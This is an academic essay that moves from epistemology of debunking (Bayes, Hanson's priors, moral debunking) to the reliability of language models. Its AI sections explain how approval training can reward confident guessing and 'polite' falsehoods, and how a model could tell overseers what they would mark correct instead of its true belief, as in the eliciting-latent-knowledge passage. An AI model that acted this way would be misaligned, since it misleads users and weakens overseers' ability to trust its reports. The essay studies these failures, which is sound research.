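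Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras use a stricter kind of safety that, like Pritchard's, also covers other beliefs Fred's method could easily have given him. Whether he meets this condition depends on how we describe his method. We could describe it as trusting what people tell him, trusting members of this society, or trusting people who have something to gain. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that this is a version of the generality problem, but say that nearly everyone faces it.

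A simpler diagnosis is that the society's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the society would have told Fred that the theorem had been proved whether or not it was true. This diagnosis requires Fred to give some probability to the theorem being false, as logical induction does with unproved sentences, even though the theorem could not have been false.

### How much doubt a cause should create

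Bourget and Mendelovici hold that a justification J for a claim p is undercut exactly when the believer learns that J is no more likely if p is true than if p is false. For example, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A, so Bob would have got one whether or not he was a good student.

We can use the same comparison to work out how confident someone should be after learning about a source. Let X be the claim that a compound is toxic, and let R be a laboratory's report that it is. Suppose a buyer gives X a probability of 0.5 before she reads the report. She thinks the laboratory would report toxicity with probability 0.9 if the compound were toxic and 0.1 if it were harmless. By Bayes' theorem,

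P(X|R) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The buyer then hears a rumour that the laboratory tosses a coin to decide what to report. If she becomes certain of this, both likelihoods become 0.5 and she should return to her original probability of 0.5 that the compound is toxic. If she thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be careful or to toss a coin, she should average the likelihoods. The chance of a report of toxicity is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the compound is toxic, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it is harmless. This gives a probability of 0.7 that the compound is toxic.

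| What the buyer thinks of the laboratory | Chance of R if toxic | Chance of R if harmless | Probability of toxicity after R |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| It tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equally likely to be careful or to toss a coin | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Equally likely to be careful or to report toxicity every time | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the report is also evidence about the laboratory. A laboratory that always reports toxicity was certain to produce R, while a careful one had an even chance, given the buyer's prior. The report therefore raises the probability that the laboratory is worthless from one half to two thirds, so the buyer ends up less confident than in the row above.

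An explanation that gives no information about reliability does not change the likelihoods. If the buyer learns only which brand of microscope the chemists used, and knows nothing about the brand, she should stay at 0.9. But the third row shows that an explanation can give her some reason for doubt without showing that the laboratory is unreliable, since a credible rumour may be enough.

Checking a chain of reasoning one step at a time can be misleading. Bourget and Mendelovici give the example of Ariadne, who learns that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class. She infers that Vera is a good student, and therefore that a certain graduate programme will admit her. Then she finds out that Fred helps to choose the programme's students and tends to block his own best students. An A+ from Fred is still evidence that a student is good, and good students are still generally more likely to get in, but Vera's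 A+ from Fred is no longer evidence that she will get in.

### Where a prior comes from

These calculations take as given the buyer's prior, the probability she gave the claim before seeing the report. That prior has causes too. Economists often assume that rational people share the same priors and disagree only because they have different information. In his 2006 paper *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson asked when people could rationally have different priors, given what they believe about where those priors came from.

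In one of his examples, two brothers, Oscar and Peter, have the same information about a business they might start. Oscar gives it an 80% chance of success, and Peter gives it 40%. They discover that the difference comes entirely from a gene for optimism that Oscar inherited and Peter did not. Each had an even chance of inheriting the gene, and it has no connection with whether businesses succeed.

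Hanson represents beliefs about the origins of priors with what he calls a pre-prior. This is a set of probabilities that covers which priors people might have received, as well as events such as the success of the business. He assumes that a rational person's prior must match her pre-prior once she takes into account which priors she and others actually received. If q stands for Oscar's pre-prior, and if he would have shared Peter's estimate without the gene, Hanson's assumption requires

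q(success | Oscar has the gene) = 0.8,

q(success | Oscar lacks the gene) = 0.4.

But Oscar believes the gene has no connection with success, so these two probabilities must be equal. He can't consistently keep his prior, accept this account of where it came from, and meet Hanson's condition. Peter has the same problem, since he lacks the gene for reasons that also have nothing to do with the business. They could go on disagreeing if they disputed the origins of their priors. Oscar might argue, for example, that optimism spread in their family because its businesses usually did well.

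Hanson's general result is that people who meet his condition, and who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors, must have the same priors. It doesn't determine which figure the brothers should choose. They could both settle on 80%, 40% or something in between, as long as the gene no longer makes a difference.

The result assumes that priors must match pre-priors, and Oscar could reject that assumption. He never had a pre-prior, because he had no beliefs before his first ones. A defender of Hanson can answer that a pre-prior describes how Oscar would judge the business if he set aside his own temperament, as he would when judging a stranger's opinion. It seems fair to ask this of him once he knows about the gene. But his judgement from that standpoint also has causes, and Peter's judgement might be different. The brothers would then need to ask where their pre-priors came from,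 and Hanson's condition on priors doesn't settle how they should answer.

### The regress challenge to moral debunkers

We can find out how often a laboratory is right by repeating its tests, but it is much less clear how to check moral beliefs. Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children, which helps explain why nearly everyone thinks parents ought to do so. Anyone who concludes from this that the belief is unjustified has to claim that selection was a poor guide to the moral truth.

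In *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, Yeo (2020) examines an objection to this kind of argument. To show that a process tracks the moral truth poorly, the debunker has to rely on other moral judgements. According to the objection, the debunker must then show that those judgements are reliable too, which requires further moral judgements, and so on without end. Some philosophers think this regress makes it impossible to debunk any moral judgement, but Yeo argues that the challenge can be answered.

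One answer uses Alston's distinction between being justified and showing that one is. The debunker needs justified judgements to argue from, but he need not have defended each of them first. This works best when he is attacking only some moral judgements. To show that disgust is a poor moral guide, for example, he can point out that it once led many people to condemn interracial marriage, and that they were wrong. The claim that they were wrong is a moral judgement, but it doesn't depend on disgust, and few of his opponents will dispute it. He can therefore use it as an independent check on disgust, as Roxanne could use a dipstick to check her gauge.

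A debunker can sometimes show that moral judgements are unreliable without saying which ones are true. Suppose 1,000 people judge whether an act is permissible. Half of them hear about the act before a second case, and 80% of these call it permissible. The other half hear about it after the second case, and only 30% call it permissible. Overall, 55% of the answers are right if the act is permissible, and 45% are right if it isn't. Either way, people's accuracy is close to chance. The debunker has to assume only that the order in which people hear about an act doesn't change whether it is permissible.

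Neither method is much help to a debunker who attacks all moral judgements at once, because he can't use any of them as a check. David Enoch, who defends objective moral truths, replies that if survival is generally good, then natural selection, which favours beliefs that help us survive, will have pushed our moral beliefs towards the truth. The debunker will object that evolution also produced the belief that survival is generally good. Korman and Locke think there is nothing wrong in principle with Enoch relying on that belief, because forbidding him to use it assumes that it has already been undermined. Nysha could not save her belief in the same way, because even if she were allowed to assume that there are monarchs in Namibia, they would have no connection with what the author wrote.

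The likelihood comparison is less favourable to Enoch. Bourget and Mendelovici suggest that if a moral belief has no further support, its only justification is the fact that we have it. That fact supports the belief that survival is good only if we would be less likely to believe it were it false. But natural selection would presumably have favoured the belief either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Enoch could say that survival could not have failed to be good, but the same kind of answer did not help Fred with Fermat's theorem.

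If the ratio is 1, the believer returns to her prior, and she may have started out thinking it very probable that survival is good. If evolution gave her that prior as well, Hanson's condition becomes relevant, but it limits her only if she thinks she could have received a different one. Charles Darwin thought that creatures with a different way of life would have had a different morality. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people were reared like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Someone who agrees with Darwin, but thinks the moral truth would have been the same for those women, has to explain why her own prior is a better guide to that truth than theirs.

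## What the training process can show about a model's reliability

The developers of a learned system know far more about its origin than people reared like hive bees could easily find out about that of their sense of duty. The developers choose the range of rules the system can learn, the examples it learns from and the score that training raises. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that on a reliabilist view a system can give justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Someone who knew everything about a system's training might hope to prove that it reliably tracks the truth.

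### A guarantee for a learner that fits its examples

Learning theory, a branch of computer science, has a result that looks like such a proof. Suppose a program has to learn which compounds are toxic. Its developers give it m labeled compounds and a finite class H of candidate rules, each of which labels every compound toxic or harmless. The program picks any rule that agrees with all m labels. A rule's error is the probability that it disagrees with the label of a new compound. We assume the m compounds and the new one are independent random draws from the same source.

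1. Take one rule whose error is greater than ε. It agrees with any single label with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| such rules. The probability that at least one of them agrees with all m labels is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
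3. Choose ε so that |H|e^(−εm) equals some small number δ. Solving for ε gives ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no rule with an error above ε fits all the examples, so the rule that the program picks has an error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m. Step 2 is needed because the program picks its rule after seeing the examples. A single bad rule is very unlikely to fit them all by luck, but it is more likely that at least one bad rule among a million will.

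If H contains 2²⁰ rules (about a million), δ is 0.05 and m is 10,000, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/10,000, or about 0.17%.

The derivation limits how often the rule disagrees with whatever process produced the labels, not how often it is wrong about toxicity. Suppose a firm had reversed every label and H contained a rule that fitted the reversed labels. The same guarantee of 0.17% would apply, but the program would be wrong about toxicity at least 99.83% of the time.

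To get a guarantee about toxicity, we have to add the labels' error rate. Whenever the rule is wrong about a compound, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. So if 2% of labels are wrong, the rule is wrong about at most 2.17% of compounds. But the 2% figure has to come from outside the training process, for example from laboratories that repeat the tests. Anyone who relies on it needs a belief about those laboratories, as in step 3 of the regress objection.

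### No free lunch

The bound also requires that some rule in H fit the labels. Developers could try to ensure this by putting every possible rule into H, but the examples would then provide no information about other compounds. For every rule that fits the examples and classifies a new compound as toxic, another would fit them equally well and classify it as harmless.

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved more general results of this kind, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with a simple example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. Whatever method she uses, she makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three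 mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is right half the time, including the method of always expecting the opposite of what has happened so far.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every history equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past observations carry no information about future ones. No one could learn anything in a world like that. Wolpert had challenged his critics to justify some other weighting, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified his own. They accept a weaker result that needs no weighting, namely that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

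Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. By a model they mean a set of candidate rules, H, which someone has to choose. If an algorithm picks the rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most √(ln|H|/2m). That is about 2.6 percentage points for a million rules (|H|) and 10,000 examples (m). An algorithm that picks the rule with the most mistakes will end up similarly close to the worst rule in H. So we have good reason to prefer the first algorithm, whichever set of this size we give it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification.

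This answers Wolpert's claim that the two algorithms are equally justified, but the answer is conditional, and Stroud was dissatisfied with answers of that form. If H contains a good rule, the algorithm will probably find one nearly as good, but we still want to know whether H contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the regress threatens to return here. To justify the choice of H, we must rely on an earlier inference with its own assumptions. We will soon reach assumptions that nobody arrived at by machine learning, and then we face David Hume's question of what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

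The regress therefore reappears as an assumption about the world. In the toxicity example, the assumption is that some rule in H fits the facts and that future compounds will come from the same source as past ones. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume was wrong to look for one principle, such as the uniformity of nature, behind all such inferences, because each inference may need only its own local assumption. Local assumptions don't end the regress, but they make each stage more manageable, because a chemist can investigate whether next year's compounds resemble this year's but has no clear way to investigate whether nature is uniform.

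Preferring simple rules does not remove the assumption either. A smaller class of rules gives a tighter bound, but it is also less likely to contain a rule that fits, so the tighter bound does not show that simple rules are more likely to be true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that no class of rules has an absolute justification, because every class is a bad choice in some situations.

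For large language models, even the relative guarantee is hard to obtain. A model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has a class of up to 2 to the power of 16 billion rules. The simple bound falls below 100% only after the model has fitted more than 11 billion independent examples without a mistake. But language models do not fit their training text perfectly, and passages of text are not independent. Subtler bounds exist, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald observed that even separating the algorithm from its class of rules is contentious in deep learning, and that researchers were still debating why deep networks predict so well.

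### What each kind of training rewards

The bound measures agreement with labels. When a language model is trained to predict the next word, the words that writers used take the place of those labels. Training therefore pushes the model towards what writers mostly wrote about a subject, whether that was true or a popular myth.

Developers then often train models on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling 2025) argues that this rewards a model for seeming sincere and helpful, whether or not its answers are accurate, and that "truth carries no gradient". The paper cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' for their quality and empathy, although nobody separately assessed the answers' accuracy.

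An example shows where he is right and where he overstates the point. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of confident wrong ones and 30% of admissions of ignorance. A model with only a 10% chance of guessing correctly gets approval 63% of the time if it guesses (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) and 30% of the time if it admits that it doesn't know, so training will favour the guess. But raters are still 1.5 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a confident wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), so there is also some pressure towards truth, which grows as raters get better at spotting mistakes.

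A third kind of training uses rewards that a program computes without a rater's judgment, for instance by running a model's code against tests or checking each step of a proof. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that these rewards differ in kind from approval, and that the target they measure matters, not how much of this later training a model receives. A good proof checker passes only valid proofs, so passing it is excellent evidence. Software tests are weaker evidence because code can pass all of them and still fail on a case they omit. Many questions have no automatic check at all, such as whether a compound kills cells, which a program can't determine from text alone.

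### Why language models hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained only on true sentences would still produce some false ones. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. When they asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

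They start from an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in this task are valid ones drawn from the training text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

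rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

The proof covers two kinds of sorting mistake. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a probability at or below the threshold. A well-calibrated model writes statements at or below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. The valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

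Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person with a date, and only one of the 365 possible dates is right. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the proportion of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the birthday examples concern a person whose birthday is given only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this result. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%.

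The exact theorem subtracts some further terms. Apart from δ, they come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples, so the 20% hardly changes. With a million examples they come to about 12 points, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%.

These results assume that every sentence in the training text is true, so true training text does not by itself make a model reliable. They also imply that knowing the training data can help us predict where a model will fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training data. But models would also reproduce a false report well if a firm published it often enough.

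A model can decline to answer, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point. A model that never errs would have to be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and later training can make it so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models is why later training usually hasn't done this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher than "I don't know", earning 0.1 points on average.

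They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, while a right answer earns one and abstaining earns zero. A model that is 80% likely to be right then averages 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% likely to be right averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it does better to abstain.

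The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This led every model to give fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

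The mathematical results in this work hold under its assumptions. The claim that grading causes hallucination to persist is a plausible account of developers' incentives, and the experiment supports it by showing that accuracy and caution conflict. A more direct test would be to train otherwise similar models under the two grading schemes and compare how often they hallucinate.

### Learning which sources to trust

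Training text contains clues about which sources are reliable, and a model that picked them up might correct for some of the falsehoods it reads. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raised this possibility. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested something similar by fine-tuning models (training them further) on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The models also saw descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with TechNews in 75%, 90% or 100% of cases, depending on the experiment. In each experiment, the models learned to repeat what TechNews had reported.

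"Reliable" in this experiment meant agreeing with the unattributed descriptions. The chatbots were fictional, and the models had no other access to facts about them. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found the same tendency with contradictory biographies. When the rest of the training data supported two sources equally, models favoured neither. As the balance shifted, they increasingly favoured the source that more of the data supported.

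Agreement between sources is a poor guide to their reliability when it comes from copying, as it did for the students with the misprinted table. A model that learned from agreement alone would give more weight to nine websites that copied one rumour than to a tenth that reported a careful survey. In the invented world of the two-model example, all the reports about the compound agree, so learning from agreement would only increase the weight the model gives the firm.

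Other researchers have tested finished models on sources supplied with the question. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that every model tested preferred information with a named source to information without one, which is sensible but easy to exploit, since anyone can attach a name. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one and told them to ignore the second when writing a summary. When the untrustworthy source was Reddit and the trustworthy one was *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia, Reddit still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model graded the summaries, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgement, and newer models have since replaced all four.

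*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (October 2026) comes closest to measuring whether models weigh a source by its likelihood ratio. It gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions along with a source's prediction and a statement of how often that source is right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its prediction has a ratio of 1 and should not change the model's answer. A source that is never right has a ratio of 0, so the model should rule out whatever it predicts. Both models instead moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases. They also moved further towards it when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%, although a lower accuracy should make the predicted answer less likely.

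Each model was tested on only 200 pairs of questions, and larger models may do better. Still, these models were given the stated accuracy and did not use it as Bayes' theorem requires. Training had given them a tendency to follow suggestions that depended only partly on whether the suggestions were evidence. The fine-tuning experiments show that models can learn to favour a source, but it would be unwise to infer that ordinary training has taught them how much weight each source deserves.

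### Inherited correction and live correction

Even a model that had learned how reliable every source is would lack information about discoveries made after its training. Reynolds builds an account of reliability around this limit. He calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. A language model can inherit this answerability from its training text. If chemists corrected their reports whenever experiments contradicted them, the text carries the effects of those corrections, and so may the model. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires more than a causal link to the text, because a model trained on propaganda also inherits corrections, but ones meant to make the message more persuasive.

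Live answerability requires that a new mismatch between a system's belief and the facts can still reach the system. Suppose that a month after a model's training ends, new experiments show that a compound is harmless. If the model works from its weights alone, those experiments cannot change its answer, however good its sources were. This is also true of a model trained with automatically checked rewards, because the checker detects mistakes and the weights change in response only during training.

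The strongest property in Reynolds's account is corrective control, the ability to detect and repair fresh errors. It belongs to what he calls an arrangement, which includes the model and any records, tools or human reviewers connected to it for a given task. He gives five conditions, which we can illustrate with a model that looks up compounds in a database of test results:

- **Target access.** New results reach the database and the model can retrieve them.
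- **Detectability.** The arrangement can register that a result conflicts with the model's answer.
- **Independence of the check.** The database does not simply repeat the model's mistakes, as it would if someone had filled it with the model's own answers.
- **Attribution.** The conflict is specific enough to indicate what needs changing.
- **Effective uptake.** The arrangement can change the answer for the better, and in time to matter.

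All five conditions must hold along one connected path. In Reynolds's example, a monitor compares a thermometer with a separate standard and correctly warns of drift, but everyone ignores the warnings. The readings stay wrong even though only uptake is missing.

These conditions let us predict how reliable a model will be on particular tasks, rather than asking whether it is reliable in general. Reynolds expects access to records to help with recent or obscure facts, but not with questions that need a new measurement. Image input should help a model more with recognising objects than with measuring them. Training on approval should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. A model that works from text alone should reproduce the style of a scholarly field better than its exact quotations, authors and reference numbers.

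Other theories also support several of these predictions. Kalai and colleagues' result about facts that appear only once also implies that models will invent obscure details. Reynolds accepts that anyone who thinks models do better with relevant information would expect records to help with some questions and instruments with others. He therefore sets himself the harder test of fixing the description of each arrangement in advance and predicting its performance on new combinations of tools and tasks more accurately than a simpler theory that counts only the information supplied.

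Reynolds proposes such tests but does not report any on real systems. One test would give medical questions to systems with and without access to guidelines, and with and without a measuring tool. The guidelines should help mainly with questions about standard recommendations, and the tool with questions about a particular patient's current state. Reynolds ran his analysis method only on simulated data, to check that it could find an advantage he had built in and recognise cases where a simpler theory was enough. As he says, simulated data cannot show that the distinctions hold for real models.

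Reynolds holds that comparing a model's answers with each other strengthens consistency without giving the model any new access to the facts. The *Nature* experiment had a different purpose, but its results are consistent with this claim. By comparing two answers, the four models could detect many of their own guesses, much as repeated readings can expose a gauge that gives random results. They made fewer errors because they abstained more often, and they also gave fewer correct answers.

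Another proposed test would examine the check's independence by comparing two equally accurate checkers, one from the same family as the model and one trained separately. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and each checker gets 50 wrong. The related checker shares 40 of its mistakes with the model, while the separate checker shares only 5.

| | Related checker | Separate checker |
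|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes that it flags | 60 | 95 |
| Correct answers that it flags | 10 | 45 |
| Mistakes left if its answer replaces the model's | 50 | 50 |
| Mistakes left if someone settles each flagged question correctly | 40 | 5 |

Reynolds predicts that the separate checker will be more valuable. In this example, that is true only if someone investigates the flagged answers. If the checker's answer just replaces the original, 50 mistakes remain with either checker, so the separate one's independence doesn't help. Investigating its flags means looking up 140 answers instead of 70, and requires a source that can settle them.

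## What a model's internals and training data can show about its beliefs

Looking up 140 flagged answers takes time, and an engineer who has a model's weights might hope to learn more by inspecting the model. A language model turns a question into an answer in a series of stages called layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The engineer can record these numbers, then run the question again with some of them changed.

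She might find the internal states and training texts that caused an answer without learning whether those causes track the truth.

### Whether a model has beliefs to inspect

Some critics think a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that these critics confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured creatures that reproduced, and some of them managed it partly by having accurate beliefs about dangers such as tigers. Similarly, a model might predict text better if it kept track of which claims are true.

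This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs. To decide whether it does, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which an internal state can meet to different degrees. Accuracy requires the state to be right about most questions we would expect the model to get right, such as whether Paris is in France. Coherence requires it to mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false, and to handle words like "and" and "not" correctly. Uniformity requires the same state, read in the same way, to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and medicines. Use requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output.

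Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text. But developers choose that text, so they could deceive a reasonable model, as the demon in philosophers' thought experiments deceives its victims. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to require accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed. The accuracy standard, like Davidson's principle of charity, applies to many beliefs at once, so a model can meet all four standards and still be wrong about one compound.

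It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone which belief a model has. We can compare what a person says with what she does, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is no clear line between the two for a model used only for conversation. If the model contradicts itself, we may have no way of deciding which statement it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether we can predict a model's different outputs from a single state of belief. It concludes that talk of belief can be useful, but grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest view on which models can have beliefs without having minds like ours, as many people already think animals can. This view is enough here, because an engineer can explain an answer by citing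 a state that plays the role of a belief, even if the state lacks other features of human belief.

### How stable a model's beliefs are

A model may support two claims equally strongly, yet its support for one may be easier to overturn. For example, it might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also rate it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this difference in three steps.

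1. They train a classifier on a model's activations to sort statements into true, false and neither. Statements about invented places and drugs belong in the last group. The model counts as believing a statement if the classifier sorts it as true, and as disbelieving it if the classifier sorts it as false.
2. For each belief P, they take every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve and give the model the sentence "Given x, P." A second classifier uses the activations to estimate Pr(P|x), the probability the model gives P in light of x.
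3. The stability of P is the proportion of these statements x for which Pr(P|x) stays above a threshold t. They set t at the lowest probability of any statement that counts as a belief.

If P stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.88. Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, released between February 2024 and March 2025.

| Subject | Typical stability | Variation in stability explained by the belief's own probability | Typical change needed to make each probability coherent |
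|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.88 | 46% | 1.5 points |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 39% | 5.2 points |
| Definitions of words | 0.74 | 47% | 6.2 points |

How strongly a model supports a claim explains less than half of the variation in stability. The same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, although this may be partly because all the models were tested with the same statements and the same kind of classifier. The probabilities almost never satisfied the rules of coherence exactly, but most were fairly close.

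Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each. Support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. In 24 of the 36, however, the margin of error for the difference included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also warn that a false belief could be extremely stable because it resists all counter-evidence.

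### Reading truth from activations

The classifiers in that study are probes, small programs that predict something about a text from a model's activations.

1. Run the model on many statements already known to be true or false, and record the activations at one layer as the model reaches the end of each statement.
2. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
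3. For a new statement, measure how far its activations lie along that direction, and classify it as true if they are closer to the true average.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more complicated probes that were right about common facts over 80% of the time. The statements they used included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, rather than truth itself.

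Later that year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions that did carry over to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether the statements' wording could explain this, by training a classifier on the wording alone. After training on statements about cities, including negated ones, that classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, no better than guessing. The probes scored 96% and 99% on two Llama 2 models, so they must have been using more than the wording.

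In another test, the wording classifier and the probe were trained on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested on statements that one is smaller. The classifier got every answer wrong. It could do this by learning that sentences starting with a big number are usually true, which works for "ninety is larger than sixty" but not for "ninety is smaller than sixty". The probe scored 7% on the smaller Llama model, which suggests it was relying on a similar cue, and 55% on the larger one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes other researchers' finding that probes cope well with simple logical changes to a statement but less well with harder general-knowledge questions.

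Even a probe that is always right may detect a state that has no effect on the model's answer. The engineer can test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answer changes from "toxic" to "harmless". If it does, she has found one of the answer's causes.

It is harder to establish whether that cause tracks the truth, because the probe was trained on statements that people had labelled. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that in any such set, truth correlates with other properties, such as acceptance by scientists. A probe that detects scientific acceptance will look like one that detects truth until scientists are mistaken. If the firm's reports have fooled the scientists in the invented world, either probe could mark "the compound is toxic" as true.

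Developers face a similar problem if they try to train a model to report its beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports include temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so the developers can reward correct answers only about the first three. An honest model would give its best guess about the sunshine. Another model might give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. Both can earn full reward in training, because they differ only on questions the developers can't check. The paper proves that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

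Their theorem does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals. But a probe's labels also cover only what people can check, so applying the probe to other questions requires assuming that it still measures the same thing. And even a perfectly honest model in the invented world would report that the compound is toxic.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's calculation from the question to the answer. The best-known example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model they studied first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. A model could also answer correctly using only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

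Researchers first replace part of each layer with a substitute that gives nearly the same results. The substitute uses many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often say what a feature responds to. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the link between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. As *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes, the researchers then work backwards from the answer to the words of the question, keeping the links that contribute most.

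According to *ADAG* (2026), people had to interpret the early graphs by hand, so they might have seen the steps they expected. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the interpretation and tests it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The intermediate step is a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. The paper reports a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less probable, and doubling its activation made the correct answer more probable. Results like these are strong evidence that the intermediate step helped cause the answer.

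*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found a similar route in a Llama model by tracing its individual units, or neurons, without a substitute, so the substitute is unlikely to have created the route. The labels are still rough, since one of the neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

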